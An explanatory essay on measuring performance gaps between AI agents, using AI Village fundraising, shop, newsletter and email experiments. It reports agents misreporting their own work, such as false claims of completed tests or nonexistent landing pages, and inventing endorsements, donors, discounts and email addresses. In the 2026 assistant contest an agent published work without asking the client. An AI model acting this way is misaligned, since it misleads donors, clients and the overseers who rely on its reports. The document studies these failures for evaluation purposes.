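# How much frontier AI models differ as agents, and why one can outperform a team of peers

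## What is an AI agent, and what counts as a gap between two of them?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking repeated actions with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. In a chat, it answers each message and then does nothing until the person writes again. An agent keeps working between messages, looking something up, acting on what it finds, reading the result and acting again, for anywhere from a dozen steps to thousands. An agent working on fundraising can set up a donation page, send many emails and sometimes raise money, whereas a chat on the subject produces only advice.

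Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies make models that can work this way, and their results as agents can differ much more than their scores on ordinary tests. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models each have a computer and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that one model raised most of the roughly $2,000 the team collected for charity that year. This may reflect a large gap between the models, but the result also depended on the software around them, the people watching and the other models in the chat.

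### How the loop runs

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Programmers call the software that runs this loop around the model the scaffold (many papers say "harness"). The scaffold puts together a prompt containing the goal, the list of tools, the agent's earlier notes and the latest events. The model replies with a tool to use and the details of how to use it, such as which text to type or which message to send. A model can't click or send anything itself, so the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to a new prompt, such as a screenshot, the text of a web page or an error message. Then the model replies again. The loop ends when the agent finishes or runs out of time, money or steps. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start.

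*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair of a model M and a harness H, written A = ⟨M, H⟩. The model interprets language, plans, and proposes the next action. The harness determines what the model sees, which actions it may take, what is stored, and how the agent checks its work and recovers from errors. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

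Memory is part of the scaffold too. Between replies, a model retains only what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, which a few hours of computer use will fill. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes one remedy. About every 40 actions, the agent writes down what it should keep, the scaffold adds this to a memory file, and the agent starts afresh with that file in its prompt. When the file grows too long, the agent rewrites it in fewer words. It then loses whatever the rewrite leaves out, unless it happens to search the old records. Binksmith mentions agents that never tweeted again after their notes left out that they had a Twitter account.

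### One email, two models

Suppose an agent has to tell a local newspaper about a charity event and write down the answer. Two models each attempt this task with the same scaffold, browser and mailbox.

They start by looking for a contact, and a search brings up the newspaper's website. In its next reply, one model opens the contact page and copies the news desk's address, while the other skips the page and fills in an address that looks right. The scaffold carries out either reply. Mistakes like this were common as recently as late 2025, when Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails and only dozens got through, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. The models can also differ in what they write. Most of those 300 emails contained false claims, for example about partnerships with charities, so even a delivered email could fail if the reader checked it.

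Then the agent sends the email, and the mail program reports that the message was sent. If the address was invented, a failure notice arrives in the inbox a minute later, but the agent finds out only if the model checks the inbox before moving on. If the model instead writes "newspaper contacted" in its notes, that record is false, even though every tool worked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

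The reply comes a day later, after the agent has done a few hundred other things and rewritten its memory file. If the file still has the newspaper's name and the open question, the agent can match the reply to the task and record it. If not, it may write to the same editor again or leave the answer unread.

Some evidence from programming suggests that habits like checking matter a good deal. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds each on 642 programming tasks. Runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had about twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. How agents spent their time depended more on the model than on the scaffold. Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching, while GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% on testing, building and automatic code checks. Most agents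 that failed had kept working in the wrong direction, and failed runs contained 1.6 to 2 times as much text from the model as successful ones.

### Observed spread and capability gap

The observed spread is the difference in recorded results between agents, whatever the cause. The capability gap is the part of that spread due to the models themselves, with tools, instructions, time and luck held equal. A scoreboard shows the observed spread, but finding the capability gap requires ruling out quite a few other causes.

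Researchers have studied the scaffold most. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds, running every combination twice on the same 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. Switching scaffolds reversed which of two models scored higher in six of nine comparisons, although three of those reversals depend on a lead of one solved attempt out of 200.

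Dan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. Across their nine combinations of model and scaffold, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. The designs of the two experiments partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and deliberately built very different scaffolds, the crudest of which couldn't retry after an error or shorten a full context. Dan and colleagues compared three finished scaffolds that programmers use. A difference in scores is weaker evidence of a difference between models when the models are similar and the scaffolds vary widely.

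Comparing models in the same scaffold is mostly fair, but the scaffold can still suit one model better than another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Some of the 28 points may come from differences in tools, since one scaffold had a different set. The figure also excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it drops to 14 if those runs count as failures. A comparison in a single scaffold could therefore give Opus a much lower or higher score than it would get in another.

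Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on the difference between ranking agents and ranking models, using 22 sets of agent tests. Their measure of reliability is

reliability = S / (S + N),

where S is the variance from lasting differences between the things compared, and N is the variance from anything else that could change their order. A value of 1 means that the ranking would hold up under new conditions. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99. For the models underneath, it ran from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding tasks helps less than one might hope, because it averages out only the noise that comes from tasks. The noise from models suiting particular scaffolds shrinks only when testers add scaffolds, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about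 0.10.

Time and computing power have to match as well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point difference for one model, on the same tasks with the same scaffold, between machines with tight limits and machines with none. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch. The installation worked on a large machine, but on a small one it ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. An equal limit is fair, but it can still favor one approach over another. This is also true of time limits. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed about 33 tasks in the tests by Dan and colleagues, and on 13 of them it hit the 50-minute limit.

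Instructions are harder, because identical ones can be unfair. The AI Village uses nearly the same scaffold for every model, but its Gemini agents get two extra reminders to prevent mistakes they kept making, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, uses a command line instead of a graphical screen. The reminders belong in a test of what a model can do, but not in a test of what it does out of the box. Binksmith reports that the organisers also checked the scaffold itself by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in one based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They noticed no major difference over four months, which is reassuring, though the check covers only one model and relies on their impression.

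In any experiment that runs for weeks, an agent's history affects its later behavior. Gemini 2.5 once filled its memory file with reports of faulty buttons, and afterwards mistook its own misclicks for more faults. Tekofsky points out that with only one copy of each model, nobody can tell whether a fresh copy would have done the same. Scores also vary by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one agent scored 0.733 on 15 customer-service tasks and 0.867 when the same test was repeated with nothing changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found differences of 2.2 to 6 points between single runs on a much larger set of programming tasks.

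### Alone, together or against each other

An agent can work alone, share a goal with a team, or compete with rivals. Only solo results come close to describing an agent by itself. In a team, the agent that set up a donation page may get the credit for money that a teammate's posts brought in, and one agent's false report can waste everyone's day. Rivals also affect each other's results. During a contest in the AI Village to win as many games as possible, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and ended up with higher totals than they would have had alone.

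Dominance means that one model produces most of a group's result, or wins most contests against its peers. It depends on the peers as much as on the model. In an invented example, five agents each send 100 emails asking for a donation. Agent A gets 6 donations and agent B gets 3. If the other three agents are weak and get 1, 0 and 0, A brings in 60% of the group's donations. If they are strong and get 5, 5 and 4, A brings in about 26%.

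| How to state the gap between A and B | With three weak agents | With three strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | 3 points | 3 points |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Rank among five | 1st and 2nd | 1st and 5th |
| Share of the group's total | 60% and 30% | 26% and 13% |

A and B perform identically in both columns. A report could still say that A barely beat B (by 3 points), that A was twice as good, that B came second or that B came last. A dominates the weak group, with 60% of the donations, but not the strong one.

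The size of a gap in real results also depends on how it is measured and on which tasks are included. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of their 642 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9%. That is a gap of 4.5 points, but it means 4 failures against about 33, or roughly one to eight. On the 51 hardest tasks the scores were 98.0% and 58.8%, a gap of 39 points, partly because a task counted as hard only if at least two of five model families had failed it. The two models also ran in different scaffolds, so all of these figures describe an observed spread, which may not come from the models alone.

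### Why count dollars at all

An outcome measure is a score taken from the world or from a simulation, such as dollars raised, orders or a final bank balance. Experimenters use these partly because an instruction like "raise money for charity" has no answer key. An agent's own report is a poor substitute because it can be false. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 reported that it had completed over 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Conventional tests can also be faulty. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of the 731 tasks in the earlier version of their test. Donations are hard for an agent to fake just by claiming to have received them, and people can use dollar totals to compare agents that pursued the same goal with different methods.

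But donations depend on more than the agents' skill. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the AI Village repeated its 2025 fundraiser with newer, far more capable models. They built several websites and made a promotional video, but raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky's explanation is that fewer people were following along, viewers could no longer join the chat and help, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty. Nobody has tested how much each factor mattered, but given this drop, dollar totals from different years are poor evidence of which models are more capable. Agents in the same campaign at least face the same public, although an agent that already has followers starts ahead.

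Early luck can also lead to more success when people see what others have done. *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) tested this with human projects by giving some of them early successes at random. In one experiment, the researchers took 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no backers yet and donated to 100 of them. According to the State University of New York, 70% of those projects attracted further donations, compared with 35% of the others. If donors treat agents' campaigns the same way, an agent that happens to get an early donation could finish well ahead of an equally able one.

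## What happened when several models shared one fundraising campaign?

On 2 April 2025, the organisers of the AI Village asked four agents to work together to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. By the end of the campaign on 9 May, they had raised $1,984. According to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, $1,481 went to Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children, and $503 to Malaria Consortium, which provides preventive malaria medicine.

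The Village belongs to AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI. Its 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, lists a team of three and a parent organisation, the US charity Sage. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who imagined giving 100 agents a computer each. His *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) explains that the project could afford only four agents for two hours a day.

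Each agent had a computer, full internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a place in the group chat. Viewers could watch the agents' screens live and write in the same chat, and they kept sending the agents advice, corrections, jokes and unrelated requests.

The campaign lasted 30 days according to the recap and 38 according to AI Digest's page about the goal. Both are probably right, because 2 April to 9 May is 38 calendar days and the agents didn't run on all of them. AI Digest's timeline lists 66 hours of running time, which fits about 30 days at slightly over two hours each.

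### What each model did

The agents first compared charities using estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell and chose Helen Keller International. They later added Malaria Consortium because some supporters in the European Union could not donate through the first fundraising page.

**Claude 3.7 Sonnet** did most of the public-facing work. It created the first donation page on JustGiving, opened a Twitter account, posted there regularly, hosted a public question session and sent a press release. It also wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who give to charities like these. Its most successful tweets were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations for malaria prevention.

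Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far from efficient. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* profile says the agent spent three computer sessions documenting plans for Twitter updates before it posted any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories in these profiles, and AI Digest warns that they may be inaccurate. The agent also drafted an email to thank donors, then made up an address to send it to. A person had to point out that the address did not exist.

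**Claude 3.5 Sonnet** tried many of the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and mostly failed. While Claude 3.7 Sonnet was setting up the donation page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck on the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which it would not tick. Later it announced for days that it had just finished drafting a press release, and continued even after noticing the repetition. Lower activity doesn't explain the difference between the two models, since AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* profile counts 149 computer actions an hour, compared with an average of 120 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over its whole ten months in the Village. The organisers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 April.

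**GPT-4o** kept pausing itself. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* (2025), written after the first week, reports that the pauses had grown from a few seconds to 12 hours and that the organisers did not know why. Between pauses, the agent spent days failing to set up a wallet for cryptocurrency donations, and AI Digest's *GPT-4o* profile reports that it repeatedly opened a drawing program when it meant to check its email. It did check donation totals and draft a list of rewards for reaching certain sums. The organisers replaced it with GPT-4.1 on 15 April.

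**o1** researched well but struggled to use the results. It made a spreadsheet comparing charities, then spent six days trying to send one press release with an attachment. In those attempts it put the subject line in the address field, attached the wrong type of file, or opened the wrong window. The team had also put o1 in charge of Reddit, but Reddit suspended its account for being a bot while it was still building up the good standing it needed to post in the relevant forums. According to AI Digest's *o1* profile, it invented three philanthropists and a family foundation when asked about major donors. It left on 16 April.

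**GPT-4.1** sent 46 chat messages an hour over its five weeks in the Village, about four times o1's rate, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* profile. It copied donors' comments into spreadsheets, but it also misreported what other agents had done, abandoned jobs it had taken on, and once posted more than 40 nearly identical messages in half an hour. The organisers eventually asked it to go back to sleep.

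**o3**, which replaced o1, made images for the campaign and, according to AI Digest's *o3* profile, built the spreadsheet for tracking donations. All the agents had trouble sharing Google documents, and their links often led teammates to an error page. On the last day, only o3 could open its spreadsheet, so it copied the updates into the chat by hand.

**Gemini 2.5 Pro** joined only for the last two weeks or so. Its main contribution was to get around the sharing problem by sending a banner image through Limewire, a different file-sharing service.

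### Who raised the money?

Tekofsky, one of the organisers, credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money, and the recap calls it "unambiguously our top performer". But neither source gives a dollar figure for any agent, nor does the page about the goal. A commenter on a web forum recalled a share of about 90%, but that figure can't count as evidence because the commenter could no longer find the breakdown and suggested that the memory might be false.

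The donation pages also don't show much about which agents raised the money. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481 under the name "Claude Sonnet", which could have meant either of two agents until 24 April. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* carries the same name, but its text is written on behalf of the whole "Agent Village team". The pages list all the money under Claude's name because of who opened the account.

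The dates of the donations are more useful. The agents' memory files contain running totals, which can be compared with the organisers' first post and the agents' final appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Total raised | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | $300 | Binksmith's post |
| About 15 April | $400 | o1's memory file |
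| 23 April | about $1,700 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory file |
| 9 May | $1,984 | the agents' final appeal |

If these figures are right, about two-thirds of the money arrived in roughly eight days. The memory files may have been out of date, and the 23 April file gives a total of $1,678 even though its two subtotals add up to $1,704. Still, its subtotal for Helen Keller International, $1,451 from 16 supporters, is consistent with the final $1,481 from 17.

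This limits how much some of the agents could have contributed. Gemini joined after all but about $300 had been raised. GPT-4o and o1 left before most of the money came in, although their earlier work may have prompted some later donations. Of the four agents on the team during the busy week (the two Claude models, GPT-4.1 and o3), only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept up a working social media campaign. This is decent support for the organisers' view.

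The models' work also overlapped. On 14 April, just before the surge, the team held its question session on Twitter. The recap credits this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but GPT-4o's log for that day includes sessions spent monitoring the event and answering questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on a document of prepared answers. The event may have had nothing to do with the surge, but if it brought in donors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's teammates deserve some of the credit.

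Much of the audience came through the organisers rather than through any agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account had 177 followers on 23 April, while AI Digest had about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers by June. AI Digest's funding appeal also mentions an article about the Village in TechCrunch, a technology news site that had approached the organisers itself. In Tekofsky's later account, people watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025. The few donor names in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory file fit this account. "ImaginativeLocust" and "HorribleSwan", who wrote "Good job Claude!", gave to the malaria page, and their names resemble those of viewers in the Village chat, such as "PracticalSlug" and "GrandPorpoise".

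Viewers and staff helped with the work too. A viewer suggested the profile picture for the Twitter account. Staff explained how to fill in forms and urged the agents to stop writing planning documents and do something else. Some viewers distracted the agents by getting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make an Arkanoid game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos. An agent that people liked talking to might have received more help, more distraction and more donations, and it's hard to say what the net effect would be.

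### Dividing the credit for a joint result

Even if everyone agreed on who did what, dividing credit for the money would require knowing what the team would have raised with different members. Suppose agent A would raise $1,500 alone, agent B would raise $200 alone, and together they would raise $2,000. The team would raise $1,800 less without A and $500 less without B. If each agent gets credit for the loss its absence would cause, the credits add up to $2,300, more than the team raised.

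The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could have joined. A adds $1,500 if it comes first and $1,800 if it comes second, so its credit is $1,650. B adds $200 if it comes first and $500 if it comes second, so its credit is $350. The two credits now add up to $2,000, and A gets 82.5% of the total.

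In general, if v(S) is the sum that a team S would raise, an agent's credit is the average of

v(S with the agent) − v(S without the agent)

over all the orders in which the full team could assemble, where S is the set of agents that joined earlier. For four agents, this takes a result for each of 15 possible teams. The Village produced one total, from a team whose membership changed three times along the way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent present throughout, so there isn't even a stretch of the campaign without it to compare with the rest.

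An agent's credit can also be negative. If GPT-4.1's messages and false reports wasted more of the others' time than its spreadsheets saved, the team would have raised more without it, and the other agents' credits would add up to more than 100% of the total. Tekofsky mentions a few experiments in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals and was typically about as effective as the whole Village. If that held for fundraising, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have raised nearly the full sum by itself. But Tekofsky gives no figures for these experiments, and a lone agent would have lacked the appeal of a group of AIs struggling through the task together, which may be why people donated.

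So Claude 3.7 Sonnet very likely did more useful fundraising than any of its teammates. The stronger claim that it raised most of the money is plausible only if "the money" means what the agents' own efforts brought in. Nobody knows how much the Village's publicity would have brought in if a weaker agent had run the Twitter account.

### The repeat in 2026

In April 2026 the organisers set the goal again, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The main fundraisers were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were all much more capable than the models of a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined near the end. The agents ran for a similar number of hours and raised $510.

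The agents produced much more than the 2025 team had. AI Digest's page on the second campaign lists a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, a quiz, a memory game and a poem that the agents would reveal when donations reached $500. Few people saw any of it. GPT-5.4 had barely 10 followers on Twitter, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gathered hundreds there.

The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had spent the week before the campaign talking to agents outside the Village, and they continued in the same places. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, so it probably had few readers there besides itself. The outreach did bring in some donors. On the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), one gift came from a person and a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6, who had met the Village's agents through their contacts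 with outside AIs. Another donor had helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

For a while the team also had the wrong target. The agents believed that the 2025 campaign had raised $232, a figure they had found on one agent's page, and celebrated when they passed it. An organiser corrected them in mid-April, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's account then published *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), which gave the true 2025 total and put the current campaign's total at $320. The agents raised another $190 after that.

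Tekofsky plausibly attributes the lower total to a smaller and less curious audience that could no longer join the chat, but doesn't mention a change in the rules. After agents sent unwanted emails in late 2025, the organisers restricted such messages, and by the second fundraiser the agents needed approval before contacting strangers. gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, called this a strict rule. The organisers introduced a tool for requesting approval partway through the campaign, and a bug in it lost all of the first day's requests. In 2025 the agents had been free to send press releases to newspapers, though o1 never managed to send any.

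The agents also still got help from people. One supporter, commenting from outside the chat, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same person found broken links in the video descriptions and complained that an automatic thank-you letter was misleading. The agents had become better at acting on advice and usually fixed such problems quickly, but they still relied on a person to notice some fairly basic things.

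| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 (17 and 9 on two pages) | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers could write in the chat | yes | no |
| Approval needed to contact strangers | no | yes |

The number of supporters fell by about a third and the average gift fell by 60%, so smaller gifts account for more of the drop in the total. (If anyone gave to both pages in 2025, they were counted twice, so the number of people fell by less and the average gift per person by more.) The size of a gift probably depends more on the donor's means and enthusiasm than on how well an agent writes. With so few donors, one extra gift of $500 would have nearly doubled the 2026 total, but it wouldn't have shown that the models were twice as good.

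Joel Becker, a funder who directed about $70,000 to AI Digest, commented under its appeal that "the effective sample size is tiny". The two fundraisers illustrate this, since each produced only one total and they had different rules and charities. Tekofsky says the 2025 models were not better fundraisers, and the agents' work in 2026 supports this.

Even when agents appeal to the same donors at the same time, someone has to record which agent brought in each gift. The organisers could have given each agent its own donation page and trackable links, publicised them all equally, and repeated the campaign with fresh copies of each model. Donors might still have favoured the agent with the funniest posts, though writing posts that appeal to donors is arguably part of fundraising skill. Separate pages would also have made the agents rivals, as they were that summer, when the organisers had each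 one open its own merchandise shop and compete for the highest profit.

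## How much did models differ when each ran its own shop, newsletter or outreach?

In the shop contest, which began on 26 June 2025, each of the four agents sold T-shirts and stickers through its own account, so each agent's sales could be counted separately. An organiser checked the accounts on 16 July and posted the final figures in the chat. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces those figures.

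| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | $5.50 |

Claude Opus 4 made nearly six times as much profit as Gemini. It took more orders (55%) and revenue (58%) than the other models combined, but slightly less profit (49%). There were so few orders that chance could have decided at least the lower rankings.

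Opus spent over an hour trying to get a "Create store" button to work before a viewer explained that the shop's name was too long. It reported its first sale, of stickers, on 30 June. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, it then published more than 25 promotional articles on Telegraph, a web-publishing tool that doesn't require email verification. Some advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 went through the checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so.

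Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold Japanese-themed designs and priced its T-shirts at $14.99. Much of its marketing never happened, as it wrote to influencers at an address that did not exist and its Google advertising campaign did not start. Tekofsky adds in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the model reported having landing pages on Instagram and Google until a fan pointed out that it had neither.

o3 got stuck on tests meant to keep out bots and opened its shop only around 8 July. Reddit's automatic moderation removed every post it made, which left it with three Telegraph articles and two products. It still got as many orders as Sonnet. If the opening date is right, o3 averaged about one order a day while it was open and Opus about one and a half, so part of Opus's lead came from opening earlier.

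Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its own account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and blamed its poor result on system failures. The human editors noted that most of these were its own misclicks and wrongly completed forms, though its terminal did have one real fault. Gemini emailed the organisers for help, ignored their reply and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". On 10 July a member of staff found that it was misusing the tool that looks up a button's position on the screen. It had opened a shop 13 days before the end but added its T-shirt only five days before, so its $22 result reflects its trouble with clicking more than its ability to sell.

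The agents also shared the mistake of offering most of their T-shirts in only one size. Printful, the company that printed the goods, requires sellers to click each size separately. One viewer bought an extra-small shirt, the only size available, and it didn't fit. After the contest, Opus tried to fix one of its shirts but left it available only in 5XL.

The results on AI Digest's page about the contest differ considerably from those in the shops' accounts. According to its summary, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus had 40 orders, o3 had none and Gemini never listed a product. Some of these errors match what the agents believed at the time, since Opus had misread its dashboard and o3 thought it had sold nothing. Human-written summaries can be imprecise too. Tekofsky's review of 2025 puts the shops' sales at $200, while the accounts show $979 in revenue and $255 in profit.

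Accounts also conflict about that August's contest to complete as many games as possible. AI Digest's timeline names Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner, partly for finishing a game of Mahjongg, but Tekofsky found that the model never matched any pieces.

### Newsletters and emails

In November 2025 the organisers asked each agent to start a newsletter on Substack, a blogging platform, and build an audience. Claude Opus 4.5's was the most popular, with 98 subscribers. Neither Tekofsky nor AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) gives the other agents' counts, so the size of Opus 4.5's lead is unknown.

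The circumstances were unusual. Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November, three days before the goal ended, but most of its rivals had been blogging since the 17th. Anthropic had just released the model, which may have attracted readers. Several rivals had also stopped writing to help o3 repair an automated script. Their fixes kept failing, partly because o3 was unknowingly editing a copy of the file in the wrong folder.

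The organisers returned to newsletters in July 2026, when they told Opus 4.5 to maximise its subscribers. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the count stayed around 1,900 for months, until the agent raised it to roughly 2,100 by giving out thousands of likes. No other model's result is comparable, because the agents had different goals. In AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, for example, the agent's goal was to earn as much play money as possible on the prediction market Manifold.

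The email campaigns of October and November 2025 allow a better comparison. The agents were promoting a daily puzzle game and a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, both of which they had built. Four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails between them, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each and o3 sent none. GPT-5's emails contained invented endorsements, as the Claude agents' did, but Gemini's were truthful.

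Tekofsky traced how one of these claims grew. The charity Heifer International sent two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the benefits website, and soon Claude agents were telling other charities that Heifer was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 repeated this even though its memory file recorded the rejection. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning. In the puzzle-game emails, most of the Claude agents were accurate at first but started inventing users and testimonials after five to ten emails, without any confusing reply to prompt it.

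Each Claude agent attempted about ten times as many emails as Gemini, with almost nothing to show for it. Heifer was the only charity that answered, and AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports no real-world impact from that goal. (It also reports no replies at all, which the two rejections contradict.)

### Contests that other models won

According to Tekofsky's review, Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025, with two clear exceptions. One was the debate tournament in September, which o3 won. That win is weak evidence of debating skill, because the agents chose the topics, teams and winners themselves. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* also describes forfeited speeches and a long stretch when the agents got sidetracked into reporting software bugs.

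The other was the December chess tournament, which DeepSeek-V3.2 won by using Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. According to Tekofsky, only agents that used Stockfish checkmated an opponent. Using Stockfish may show resourcefulness, but the win is not evidence that DeepSeek was the best chess player among the models.

Newer models have narrowed some of the differences. In the week of 29 June 2026, the strongest agents competed to be the best assistant. Each day one agent played a client with a project, and the others did the work. One client was the owner of a printing studio who needed a festival programme on a $9,500 budget. AI Digest reports that the agents unanimously voted Claude Opus 4.8 the winner and called GPT-5.5 an "extremely close second". Clients had approved more work from Opus than from any other agent. GPT-5.5 was better known for checking, and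 caught an error in the vendors' prices.

Gemini 3.5 Flash hurt its standing by inventing details, including a street address, a contact email and the price of a paper it had not looked up. On the last day it published three things without asking the client. The agents caught most of these problems themselves, which the Claude agents of 2025 had failed to do with the Heifer story. But a vote among contestants is a subjective measure of success, and Claude models played the client on three of the five days, so they may have favored work that resembled their own.

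The Claude models haven't always led since. AI Digest reports that GPT-5.2 was six points ahead after the first day of a week of challenges in February 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5 second.

### Activity, planning and truthfulness

Opus 4 may have won the shop contest because it was more active. It published at least eight times as many articles as o3 and got three times as many orders. But nobody recorded how many people read the articles, and Tekofsky notes that the Village's viewers often served as its customers, so they could have found the shops without reading any advertising. The 300 emails are a clearer test of whether activity helps, because the agents chose the recipients, and those emails achieved almost nothing. Opus 4.5's thousands of likes seemed to bring in readers, but they increased its subscribers by only about a tenth.

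Planning mattered less in 2025 than one might expect, mainly because the agents carried out so little of what they planned. Their results depended heavily on getting a product listed at all. Sonnet arguably had the most sophisticated marketing plan of the four shopkeepers, but its emails bounced and its advertisements never ran. It still came second, probably because it had a working shop early and earned more on each sale.

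Exaggeration went largely unpunished in the shop contest, but there is no good evidence that it helped. We don't know whether Opus's invented discount attracted buyers or put them off, because nobody asked them. In the 2026 assistant contest, Gemini clearly lost votes for false statements because the clients checked the work. An agent that sells to strangers once may face fewer consequences for false claims than one that has to satisfy the same client all day.

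### Why did the Claude models lead in 2025?

One explanation is that they stayed on task. Tekofsky describes o3 and GPT-5 neglecting their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to despair and give up. Persistence alone can't explain the difference, because AI Digest's profile of o3 calls it the agent most tolerant of technical frustration, willing to repeat a broken approach dozens of times. But o3 didn't regularly check whether its work still served the goal. The organisers could test this explanation by running several fresh copies of each model, half of them in a scaffold that regularly prompts the model to explain how its current action will bring in a sale. If o3 then came close to Opus, distraction would explain much of the gap.

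Gemini's trouble with buttons suggests a simpler cause for its weaker sales. Agents in the Village mostly worked through a graphical screen, and a model that clicks badly will look bad at any task done that way. The screen may also have held agents back at chess. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* reports that most agents gave up on the website's graphical interface and wrote programs that sent their moves directly, after which they played very quickly. Repeating the shop contest with text commands for creating products and setting prices would test this explanation. If Gemini's sales caught up, poor screen control would account for most of its gap in 2025.

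Gemini's memory may have made its problem worse, because Gemini had filled its notes with reports of faults and came to expect them. Researchers could test whether the pessimism comes from the memory file or the model by giving Gemini's file to a Claude model and a clean one to Gemini.

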